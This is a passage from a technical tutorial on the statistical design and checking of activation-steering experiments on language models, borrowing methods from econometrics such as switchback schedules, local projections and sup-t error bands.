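Economists and technology companies use similar designs, called switchback experiments, when they have only one system to study. An electricity supplier, for example, might switch a high-price signal on and off to learn how far demand falls at once and how much of it returns later in the day. Nakakita and Nakatsuma (2026), in *Calibrated Horizon-Weighted Local Projection Designs for Markov Switchbacks*, work out how to choose the schedule when the aim is a response curve. With independent coin flips, $N$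 positions and errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard error at each horizon is approximately

$$\text{SE}(\hat\beta_h) \approx \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N\,p(1-p)}}$$

The table applies this to 20,000 positions and $\sigma = 1$. The last column gives the latest horizon at which the tone's response to a unit push in the invented system is at least 1.96 standard errors.

| Probability of steering | Average tokens per push | Standard error | Response visible up to horizon |
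|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50 | 0.051 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.024 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.016 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.014 | 7 |

Raising $p$ from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the standard error by 40% but adds only one token to the visible curve, because the response shrinks by about a third at each step.

These figures do not account for differences between answers. Suppose the 20,000 positions come from 40 answers of 500 tokens, and the response varies between answers with a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard error at $p = 0.5$ then rises from 0.014 to 0.021. With 400 answers of 50 tokens it would be 0.015, but short answers make long horizons harder to measure.

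Even so, the design needs fewer runs than paired comparisons. To reach a standard error of 0.014, a researcher would need 10,000 pairs of independent runs, each supplying one outcome per horizon. If shared random numbers gave the two outcomes a correlation of 0.9, the researcher would still need 1,000 pairs. When the text is fixed, the researcher can improve the random schedule further by subtracting the outcome of an unsteered run at each token, which removes all the variation due to the text itself and leaves only the effects of the pushes.

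The coin flips should be independent if the researcher wants to see each horizon separately. Suppose the schedule repeats its previous setting with probability 0.85, so that steering comes in runs of 6.7 tokens on average. A push at one token then makes pushes at its neighbours more likely, and a simple local projection gives the first push credit for their effects. Nakakita and Nakatsuma show that, with a correlation of $r$ between neighbouring settings, the simple regression estimates

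$$\beta_h^{\text{simple}} = \sum_{\ell} g_\ell\, r^{|h-\ell|}$$

where $g_\ell$ is the true response after $\ell$ tokens. Here $r = 0.7$, and in the invented system the estimate at horizon zero is 0.84, when the true response is 0.4. Including all the recent pushes in one regression removes the error:

$$y_t = \alpha + g_0 s_t + g_1 s_{t-1} + \dots + g_H s_{t-H} + u_t$$

Steering in runs helps when the researcher wants to estimate the total of the first eight responses. Runs with $r = 0.7$ reduce the standard error of that total from 0.040 to 0.021, but they raise the standard errors for most of the individual horizons by 71%, from 0.014 to 0.024. In a test that added known responses to half-hourly electricity data from London, estimates of a cumulative effect had about four times the variance with independent flips as with the best schedule.

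A randomly drawn schedule can also, by chance, give a higher variance than the formula predicts. Nakakita and Nakatsuma simulated experiments of 2,000 periods with the treatment on 5% of the time, in runs of consecutive periods. In a tenth of the schedules, the variance was at least 1.8 times the predicted value. A researcher can draw the coin flips before the experiment and check them without harm, as long as they do so without looking at any outcomes.

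### A pulse among other pulses

In a linear system, the random schedule gives the same answer as a single pulse. But in a transformer, the effect of a push can depend on the effects of the other pushes, and the regression averages over all the combinations the coin flips produce. In Rambachan and Shephard's notation, the regression compares treatment paths that differ at one token, averaged over the treatments at all the others.

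In the earlier example, two pushes together raise the log-odds by 1.5 instead of 2. A push adds 1 if the other token is unsteered and 0.5 if it is steered, so its average effect is $1 - 0.5p$, where $p$ is the probability that the other token is steered. The schedule gives 0.95 at $p = 0.1$ and 0.75 at $p = 0.5$. Both values are correct, as is the effect of an isolated pulse, which is 1 and is the impulse response.

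A low $p$ brings the estimate closer to that of a single pulse but doesn't isolate the pushes completely. At $p = 0.1$, 47% of pushes have at least one other push in the six tokens before them, compared with 98% at $p = 0.5$. One solution is to run the experiment at two or three low values of $p$ and extrapolate the estimates linearly to $p = 0$. Comparing the result with a few isolated pulses would then check it directly.

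### What a regression on known pushes estimates

The strength of the push can also vary at random. In *Dynamic Causal Effects in a Nonlinear World*, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller give the exact weights with which a linear regression averages the effects of small changes at different strengths:

$$\omega(x) = \frac{\text{Cov}(\mathbf{1}\{X \ge x\},\, X)}{\text{Var}(X)}$$

$X$ is the random strength, and $\mathbf{1}\{X \ge x\}$ equals 1 when $X$ is at least $x$ and 0 otherwise. The weights are never negative, so if a stronger push always makes the text more hostile, the estimate will have the right sign. The weights are largest at the average strength. They depend only on how the researcher drew the strengths, so they are the same at every horizon and cannot cause a change in the curve.

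For example, suppose a push of strength $x$ produces a response of $x - 0.1x^3$. If the strengths follow a standard normal distribution, the regression averages over them and estimates an effect of 0.7 per unit. But a push of 1 produces 0.9, and a push of 2 produces 1.2, or 0.6 per unit. An on/off schedule uses only one strength, so the regression estimates the effect of that particular push, which is usually the quantity of interest in a steering experiment.

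Adding a squared term to the regression to capture the curvature can make the estimates worse. If the true response is $1 - e^{-x}$, a stronger push always has a larger effect. But with standard normal strengths, the regression with a squared term estimates the slope as $1.65(1 - x)$, which is negative for every push stronger than 1. Comparing a few fixed strengths avoids this problem.

These guarantees depend on knowing the pushes, so they don't cover methods that look for shocks in recorded activations using changes in variance or non-Gaussian distributions. A change in variance shows that a concept fluctuates more in some texts, but not what happens when its average level rises. Suppose a concept makes the tone more hostile in half of all contexts and friendlier in the other half, and shifts a second measure in the same way. Its average effect on both measures is zero, but when the concept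 fluctuates more, both measures also fluctuate more and move together, so the method produces an estimated effect of one measure on the other.

That method can be tested, because if the system is linear and only one shock has changed its variance, the difference between the two covariance matrices should have rank one. The invented system meets this condition, since $3 \times 0.48 = 1.2 \times 1.2$. The method based on non-Gaussianity has no general test. Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller explain that any set of variables can be written as some nonlinear function of independent ones, so without linearity, almost any function of the data could count as a shock.

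### The Jacobian lens

Gradients offer a way to measure the effect of a very small push without running the model again for each direction. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use them in a method called the Jacobian lens, which translates an activation into the words it disposes the model to produce. For each layer $\ell$, they compute the matrix

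$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_j^{(L)}}{\partial h_i^{(\ell)}}\right], \qquad j \ge i$$

The derivative measures how a tiny change in the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $i$ would change the vector at token $j$ in the final layer, $L$. $J_\ell$ is the average of this derivative over every starting token $i$, every token $j$ from $i$ onward, and 1,000 prompts resembling pretraining text. Multiplying an activation $h_i^{(\ell)}$ by $J_\ell$, normalising the result and applying the model's output matrix gives word probabilities. Averaging over many contexts is meant to separate the model's general disposition to say a word from its use of a concept in one particular text.

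This is close to an average impulse response, except that it combines all the horizons. In the invented system with a fixed text, a push changes the preferred tone by 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 over the first four tokens, an average of 0.19. A push with effects of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 has the same average, although its effect grows over time. If every pair of tokens counts equally, short distances also get more weight, because a text of 100 tokens has 100 pairs at distance 0 but only ten at distance 90. Gurnee and colleagues report that their qualitative results hold even if they count only the effect on the current token. The lens can therefore be useful for reading concepts while giving little information about how long their effects last.

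Keeping the horizons apart would give the whole curve:

$$J_\ell^{(h)} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{i+h}^{(L)}}{\partial h_i^{(\ell)}}\right]$$

Multiplying this matrix by a concept direction $v$ gives the average response, $h$ tokens later, to a very small pulse along $v$. The tokens stay fixed while the gradient is computed, so the response at later tokens includes only the hidden-state channel. To include the text channel, the researcher has to let the model generate text.

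Like attribution patching, the lens relies on a derivative, which can poorly predict the effect of a push of ordinary size. For example, if the response to a push of strength $x$ is $x^3$, the slope at zero predicts no effect, but a push of 3 has an effect of 27. It is best to use the lens to find directions and layers worth testing, then measure their effects with paired runs at full strength.

### Error bands for the whole curve

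Most published impulse responses have a 95% band at each horizon. If the estimates at eight horizons are independent, the chance that all eight bands contain the true values is $0.95^8$, or 66%. Anyone who searches such a curve for a second peak or the point where the effect ends will often be misled by noise.

Inoue and colleagues describe the sup-t band, which covers the whole curve with 95% probability. The researcher first estimates how the errors at different horizons vary together. For paired runs, these covariances come directly from the differences across prompts. The researcher then draws thousands of random curves with the same covariances, divides each point by its standard error, and records the largest absolute value in each curve. At each horizon, the band extends above and below the estimate by the standard error times the 95th percentile of these values.

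For eight independent horizons, the multiplier is 2.73 instead of the usual 1.96. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% error rate by the number of horizons, gives almost the same value. The sup-t band is narrower when the horizons are strongly correlated, as they may be if one early word changes the rest of an answer. In the random-schedule example, the response is visible for one token fewer with a multiplier of 2.73, up to horizon 5 at $p = 0.1$ and horizon 6 at $p = 0.5$.

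Inoue and colleagues suggest a significance band for testing only whether the push has any effect. The band is centred on zero and shows how far the estimates would stray if there were no response, again with a Bonferroni correction for the number of horizons. A real effect can stay inside this band at every horizon. In the invented system, none of the responses at horizons 7 to 12 would stand out after the correction, but they sum to 0.087, with a standard error of 0.035 at $p = 0.5$. A researcher who had decided beforehand to test that sum would probably find the effect.

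The researcher can also check whether a few answers produce most of the estimate. In *Opening the Black Box of Local Projections*, Goulet Coulombe and Klieber (2025) rewrite the estimated response as a weighted sum of the observed outcomes, which gives each episode's contribution. When they applied this to a well-known estimate of how government spending affects the US economy in recessions, a tenth of the observations supplied 90% of the total contributions, nearly all from the Second World War. In a steering experiment, the equivalent might be three answers out of 200 that turned into long rants. If the researcher adds up the contributions prompt by prompt, in random order, the total should rise fairly steadily, and a sudden jump would show which answer to read.

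### Searching many layers and positions

A search over 32 layers, ten token positions and eight horizons produces 2,560 estimates. If steering had no effect anywhere, about 128 of them would pass an ordinary 5% test. A Bonferroni correction raises the threshold to 4.27 standard errors, so with a standard error of 0.014, an effect has to reach 0.060 to be significant.

That is stricter than necessary, because neighbouring layers tend to give similar results. Applying the sup-t method to all 2,560 estimates together accounts for their correlation. Choosing the layer and position on separate prompts is better still, because it leaves only eight comparisons, so an effect of 0.039 is enough.

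Even a corrected test against zero can be too easy to pass. In a fixed-text run, nearly any vector changes the later predictions slightly, and with enough texts the change becomes statistically significant. It is more useful to compare the concept vector with random vectors of the same length. For each vector, the researcher records the largest response anywhere on the curve, then ranks the concept vector among the random ones. If it were no different from them, it would rank first one time in 25 with 24 random vectors, and one time in 100 with 99. If the researcher chose the concept vector's layer and position by searching on the same prompts, they have to repeat that search for each random vector and use the best layer and position it finds.

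## Checking for size dependence and self-correction

A concept vector can have a larger effect than every random vector at one strength and behave quite differently at another. This cannot happen in a linear system, because the response scales with the push and changes sign with it. In the invented system for hostility and tone, a unit pulse immediately raises the tone by 0.4, so a pulse of 2 raises it by 0.8 and a pulse of −1 lowers it by 0.4. Later responses scale the same way, so one curve, rescaled, describes the response to a pulse of any size. A researcher who steers a transformer has to check whether one curve is enough. A small response also needs explaining, because later parts of the model may have offset a push that was effective at first.

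### Several strengths and both signs

The basic check repeats the experiment at several strengths, with the same site, prompts and random numbers. Let $R(\alpha)$ be the response at one horizon to a push of strength $\alpha$. If the system is linear, $R(\alpha)/\alpha$ is the same for every strength, positive or negative. These invented responses show some ways in which it can fail:

| Kind of response | α = −2 | α = −1 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
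|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Saturation | −0.45 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| Threshold | −0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Same sign for opposite pushes | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Linear plus same-signed | −1.2 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

A same-signed response often means that steering damages the text. If a judge gives garbled answers a low hostility score, pushing hard in either direction will seem to reduce hostility. The last row adds this damage to a linear effect. Anyone who tried only positive strengths would see 0.3 and 0.4 and diagnose saturation. Running both signs separates the two parts:

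$$\text{sign-following part} = \frac{R(\alpha) - R(-\alpha)}{2}, \qquad \text{same-signed part} = \frac{R(\alpha) + R(-\alpha)}{2}$$

At a strength of 2 these are 0.8 and −0.4, which recovers the linear effect and the damage.

Economists who observe shocks of many sizes can run a similar test inside a local projection. *Uncovering Nonlinearities with Local Projections* (Bousquet, 2025) uses separate coefficients for large negative, small negative, small positive and large positive shocks, scaled so that all four are equal if the response is linear. Each coefficient also draws on shocks near zero, so the test detects curvature better than it locates it. In a steering experiment with a few fixed strengths, it is simpler to compare $R(\alpha)/\alpha$ directly.

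Weak pushes need more runs to measure the effect per unit with the same precision. If every response has a standard error of 0.02, the effect per unit has a standard error of 0.04 at a strength of 0.5 but only 0.01 at a strength of 2, so the weaker push needs 16 times as many runs to match the stronger one's precision. The comparison also has to cover every horizon, because a response can be linear at the first token but not at the twentieth, once different words have entered the text.

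### When the curve comes from the scale

Some apparent nonlinearity comes from measuring probabilities rather than log-odds. Suppose the next word is "hateful" with probability 1%, "rude" with 9% and a neutral word with 90%, and each unit of steering raises the score of "hateful" by 2 and that of "rude" by 1. The probability of "rude" rises to 32% at a strength of 2, then falls to 14% at a strength of 4 because "hateful" has overtaken it. The combined probability of the two hostile words rises from 10% to 57% and then 97%. The log-odds of "rude" against the neutral word rise by exactly 1 with each unit of steering.

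Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove that this pattern holds generally in a simplified language model. As steering strength increases, most words for the target concept become more likely and then less likely, while the concept's total probability follows an S-shaped curve. They found much the same in eleven real models, although at some layers and strengths punctuation came to dominate the output and the concept faded. *What Can We Actually Steer?* reports that the expression of personality traits similarly peaked at low to moderate strengths and then fell, while coherence fell throughout. Only a minority of traits, mostly to do with style or format, gained from stronger steering.

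Taimeskhanov and colleagues also show why damage tends to have the same sign for opposite pushes. They measure it with the cross-entropy, the average penalty for assigning low probability to the word that really comes next. For small $\alpha$, it increases by approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha^2 \sum_j \pi_j\, \mathrm{Var}_j(M)$$

where $\pi_j$ is the frequency of context $j$, and $M$ measures how strongly steering favours each possible next word. There is no term in $\alpha$ itself, because a perfectly trained model already makes the best available predictions and moving either way makes them worse. Real models are not perfectly trained, but on a million tokens of web text they also had a U-shaped penalty around zero. Any outcome that depends on the general quality of the text, such as accuracy on a test, is therefore likely to have a same-signed part.

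### Direction and norm

Adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of an activation. Perpendicular vectors of length 20, 40 and 80 turn an activation of length 20 by 45, 63 and 76 degrees, and a perpendicular vector of any length turns it by less than 90. Since each layer rescales its input before using it, this limit on rotation can produce saturation by itself. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that when very strong steering is applied at every position, the output depends only on the steering vector and not on the prompt. At such strengths, the experiment measures which words the vector makes more likely, not how the model uses the concept.

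*Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (Vardhan and Teja, 2026) compared rotating Pythia-410M's activations in random directions with stretching and shrinking them. The paper tested both changes at all tokens in eight middle layers, and matched their sizes so that each moved an activation vector the same distance. At a distance of 1, with typical vector lengths of 15 to 25, rotation raised the prediction loss by 0.368 and rescaling raised it by 0.009, a ratio of 42.9 before rounding. At a distance of 20, the ratio was 1.4.

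Grammar showed the opposite pattern. The model chose the correct verb form in 89.5% of sentence pairs. At a distance of 5, rotation lowered this only to 87.9%, while rescaling lowered it to 69.1%. Restoring the original attention outputs undid more of the damage from rotation, and restoring the original normalisation outputs undid more of the damage from rescaling, but neither undid more than about 30%.

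These results may not hold for the models that researchers usually steer. TinyLlama uses a different normalisation, RMSNorm, as do Llama and Qwen models. In TinyLlama, small changes in length raised the loss about five times as much as rotations did. It isn't obvious why the result reversed, since both kinds of normalisation remove a vector's overall length.

It is safer to test direction and norm separately in the model under study. One control run adds the steering vector, then rescales the result to the activation's original norm. Another keeps the activation's original direction but rescales it to the norm it would have after steering. If the second run also changes the outcome, some of the steering effect is unrelated to the concept.

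### The natural range

The strength of a push is easier to interpret when it is measured in standard deviations of the activations' ordinary variation along the concept direction. To measure this variation, the researcher runs the model once over a varied set of texts and records how far each activation at the chosen layer extends along that direction. A push of two standard deviations usually stays within the recorded range. The function vectors that were 26 and 77 times as long as the natural change are far outside any such range.

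An activation can also be unnatural although each part of it is ordinary. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give the example of activations that fill a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but taking one coordinate from each can give (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. They found that three common methods, including patching along a mean difference, moved activations away from their natural distribution.

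The departure is harmless for claims about behaviour if it doesn't affect what the later layers compute. It can be misleading if it activates a pathway that ordinary text never uses, because the output may then change as the researcher predicted, but for a different reason. Researchers can't tell which has happened just by checking that the output looks normal. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) deliberately adds such dormant pathways to real models, so methods for detecting them can be scored against a known answer.

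Steering can fail to move a concept's reading in the steering direction even at fairly modest strengths. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, a strength of 0.3 moved the steered concept's reading in that direction for 48 of 53 concepts in a 32-billion-parameter model and for 36 in a 7-billion-parameter model. When texts about a narrower concept were steered with its parent's vector, the parent's reading no longer moved in the steering direction at strengths of 1.3 and above.

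A single direction may also be a poor fit from the start. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* examined 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat, and on individual prompts the vectors changed some of them in the wrong direction. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired examples pointed the same way, and when examples with and without the behaviour were well separated along the vector. These are correlations across behaviours, so they do not prove that nonlinear representations cause the failures. But both measures take little compute and can be calculated before any steering, and low values are a good reason to expect the response to vary from prompt to prompt.

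### Compensation by later components

A push can stay within the natural range and still have a small effect because later components offset it. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues removed layers from the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and found that other layers partly made up for the loss. They called this the Hydra effect. Earlier work on GPT-2 had found backup attention heads that took over when others stopped working.

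Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, account for such compensation exactly. They used sentences in which the model must name the person who receives something, and damaged the heads that retrieve the name. The fall in the output, $H$, is

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

where $D$ is the direct contribution the damaged heads lost. $R$ is the relief from other heads that normally *suppress* the name and now do so less, $B$ is the change in all remaining components, and $N$ comes from the final normalisation. When they removed ten heads from GPT-2 XL, these three terms restored 0.97 logits, including 0.32 from weaker suppression and 0.51 from the remaining components.

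Compensation can make important heads look useless. In Pythia-410M, rounding the weights of ten heads very coarsely reduced their direct contribution by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54. In another test, removing heads that contributed 0.5 logits slightly improved this model's output, while the same loss in Pythia-12B lowered the output by 0.38. The smaller model normally suppressed the name by 1.1 logits and the larger one by 0.2, so the smaller one could compensate much more by reducing that suppression. The change in output correctly shows what happens without the heads, but it is the wrong measure of how much they contribute when the model runs normally.

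Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensation is not an emergency response at all. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied these neurons gradually between their value on a true statement and their value on its false counterpart. On this scale a dose of $\lambda = 1$ is the normal value, 0 is the midpoint and −1 is the value from the opposite statement. The contribution of a later component $r$ was close to a straight line:

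$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

Of 81 later components, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Components with negative slopes oppose the main neurons in every ordinary run, and their opposition weakens when the signal does. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the response at other doses reasonably well, but the response levelled off beyond −1. The components came from a list selected for links to words such as "true" and "false" on a single task, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

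The dose test doesn't detect this kind of compensation. If a later component always cancels 60% of a push, the response is smaller, but it still doubles when the push doubles and changes sign when the push does.

The dose scale also shows why setting a neuron to zero is a poor way to remove its signal. Suppose a neuron has the value 6 on true statements and 2 on false ones. The midpoint is 4, so zero corresponds to a dose of −2. On a true statement, setting the neuron to zero therefore reverses the signal and makes it much stronger than it would be on a false statement.

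### Correction by the next layer

Compensation also occurs between neighbouring layers in normal text. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, a layer partly reverses what the previous layer added to the residual stream. When they doubled a layer's contribution in the next layer's input, the next layer opposed it more. When they removed it, the next layer often added some of it back. The next layer almost completely removed changes along some directions but amplified changes along others by about half.

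The correction began to weaken once Patrawala and colleagues amplified the earlier layer beyond twice its normal output. They suggest that this is why steering often needs such large vectors. If the next layer cancels 60% of a push but never more than 1.2 units, pushes of 1, 2 and 4 leave 0.4, 0.8 and 2.8, which resembles a threshold. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by steering along directions that the next layer does not correct. A researcher can test it by measuring how much of the added vector remains after each layer, at several strengths.

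### Interactions in patching

Patching has a related problem, which Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, trace to interaction effects. Let $Y_{11}$ be the output when a component and the rest of the model both have their clean values, $Y_{01}$ the output when only the component is corrupted, $Y_{10}$ when only the rest is, and $Y_{00}$ when both are. The interaction is

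$$\text{INT} = Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00}$$

The interaction equals the effect of corrupting the component minus the effect of restoring it. For a backup head, the four outputs might be $Y_{11} = 3$, $Y_{01} = 3$, $Y_{10} = 2$ and $Y_{00} = 0$. Corrupting the head has no effect, but restoring it adds 2, as in the earlier circuit that needs only one of two components. The interaction is therefore $0 - 2 = -2$, which shows that the head is important even though corrupting it did not reveal this.

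The interaction grows with the distance between the clean and corrupted activations, and it vanishes if the rest of the computation is linear between them. When prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, corrupting and restoring ranked the heads of GPT-2 almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. With less similar prompts, the correlation fell as low as 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. Removing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small did less damage than removing only the 26 in the known circuit. Using similar prompts therefore helps keep the interaction small in patching, as using weak pushes does in steering.

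### Correction in the text

A model can also counteract steering in the text it writes. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering every generated token towards something unrelated. In one case, they steered Llama-3.3-70B towards body positions while it explained how to calculate a probability. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly sensible explanation while the steering was still on.

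When steered, Llama-3.3-70B explicitly restarted in 7.4% of its answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%, the rate of what the researchers call Endogenous Steering Resistance. The other four models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, stayed below 1%. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 answers. The largest model had the highest rate, but with only five models from two families, the effect of size cannot be separated from differences in training. The count also includes only explicit restarts, so it excludes answers that returned to the question without one.

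To look for a mechanism, McKenzie and colleagues found 26 sparse-autoencoder features that responded differently depending on whether an answer matched the question. Setting these features to zero reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% of answers, and successful corrections from 3.8% to 2.8%. Removing random features of similar activity had no such effect. The features contribute to self-correction, but three quarters of the restarts still occurred without them.

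The words already written were enough to trigger a restart. When the researchers gave the unsteered model the beginning of a derailed answer, it restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% under steering. About 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about half under steering. Steering therefore seems to hinder self-correction, and the model can restart without detecting the added vector.

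It is less clear why the model recovers after the restart. Under steering, continuations scored 8.7 for relevance with no earlier text, 30.4 after a relevant passage written without steering, and 54.5 when they followed the model's own correction. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that recent relevant text explains only about half of the recovery. But they chose the self-correction episodes because the correction had succeeded, while the other continuations were new samples, so selection may account for some of the gap.

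Self-correction also depends on steering strength. It was most common just below the strength at which first attempts scored 30 out of 100. Weaker steering gave the model little to correct, and stronger steering produced repetition. A dose curve for the finished answer could therefore dip at intermediate strengths where a curve for the first few tokens does not.

### Why a response fades

A response that shrinks over 20 tokens has at least three possible explanations. The altered keys and values may simply matter less to later tokens, which is decay. Later components may be offsetting an effect that is still present. Or the model may have written something that turns the text back. Three versions of the same experiment separate them. The invented figures below are for a push whose effect starts at 0.8, measured 20 tokens later by adding the same question to every text:

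| Cause | Model writes freely | Text fixed | Text fixed, opposing components held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decay | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Compensation | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Correction in the text | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The fixed text should come from the unsteered model. In the last column, the researcher holds the suspected components at their values from the unsteered run. Holding *every* later component would block the effect altogether, so the researcher should hold only a narrow set. As with the layer, the researcher should choose these components using different prompts from those in the test. Gupta and colleagues used separate prompts for choosing and testing, and used components that had hardly responded as a control.

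Real cases will be mixtures, and ordinary feedback through the text may raise the values in the first column. If the steering continues at every token, the decay of a single push cannot explain a falling response. The remaining possibilities are the other two explanations and a change in the text's topic.

### The Lucas critique

Economists have a more basic worry about large interventions. In 1976, Robert Lucas argued that estimates made under one policy cannot predict the effects of a new one, because the coefficients of an econometric model reflect how people make decisions, and people decide differently when policy changes. In past data, for example, high inflation went with low unemployment. If a government tried to exploit this by keeping inflation permanently high, people would come to expect it and the relationship would disappear.

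Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest Policy Interventions*, respond that not every intervention is a new policy. They call an intervention modest if it doesn't significantly change what people believe about the policy in force. In their model of the postwar United States, many interventions that the Federal Reserve routinely considered were modest, and a linear model could forecast their effects reliably. They judge whether an intervention is modest by comparing its direct effect with how much such effects have normally varied in the past. By this measure, they found that a small but persistent intervention is more likely to make a linear model's forecasts unreliable than a large but brief one.

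The critique applies only partly to steering. The weights are fixed, so a push doesn't change the function that turns activations into text. But a slope measured within the natural range is an approximation that may fail outside it, as it did for the components whose response levelled off beyond a dose of −1. The researcher can detect this extrapolation error by measuring at the larger dose, which a central bank can rarely do.

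Self-correction is closer to what Lucas described, since the model reacts to the effects of the intervention and then behaves differently. But here too the model's rule for responding to text is fixed, and only the text has changed. The critique would apply in full if someone trained the model while steering it, because the weights could then adapt to the steering.

The idea of modesty carries over as a rule of thumb. Suppose a concept's activation has a standard deviation of 1 and varies independently from token to token. Its average over 100 tokens then has a standard deviation of 0.1. Adding 3 at a single token moves that average by 0.03, or 0.3 standard deviations, while adding 0.5 at every token moves it by 0.5, or five standard deviations. If neighbouring tokens had a correlation of 0.9, the second shift would be only about one standard deviation, so the researcher has to measure natural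 variation over the same span as the intervention. Modesty in this sense concerns only one direction, and the activation can still be unusual in others.

### Symptoms, causes and next tests

| Symptom | Likely causes | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling the strength adds little | Probability near its limit; the vector already dominates the activation's direction | Use log-odds; measure the angle; try weaker pushes |
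| No effect until a certain strength | Greedy decoding; correction by the next layer; a dormant pathway | Measure next-token scores; track the added vector through the layers; compare with the natural range |
| Opposite pushes have the same effect | General damage; effects that depend on the square of the push | Split the response into its two parts; repeat with random vectors |
| The concept becomes stronger, then weaker, as strength rises | One word replacing another; incoherent text; self-correction | Add up all words for the concept; score coherence; read the answers for restarts |
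| Stretching the activation has the same effect as steering | Sensitivity to length | Steer again with the original length restored |
| Removing a component changes nothing | It is unimportant; other components compensate | Measure its direct contribution; restore it in a corrupted run; hold the components that respond |
| The sign of the effect differs between prompts | One direction fits the concept poorly; the prompts differ in kind | Check whether the example pairs agree on the direction; estimate the effect for each prompt |
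| The response fades after a pulse | Decay; compensation; correction in the text | Fix the text, then hold the opposing components |
| The model returns to the subject during steering | Its own words trigger a restart; internal resistance | Give the same words to the unsteered model; remove the suspected features |
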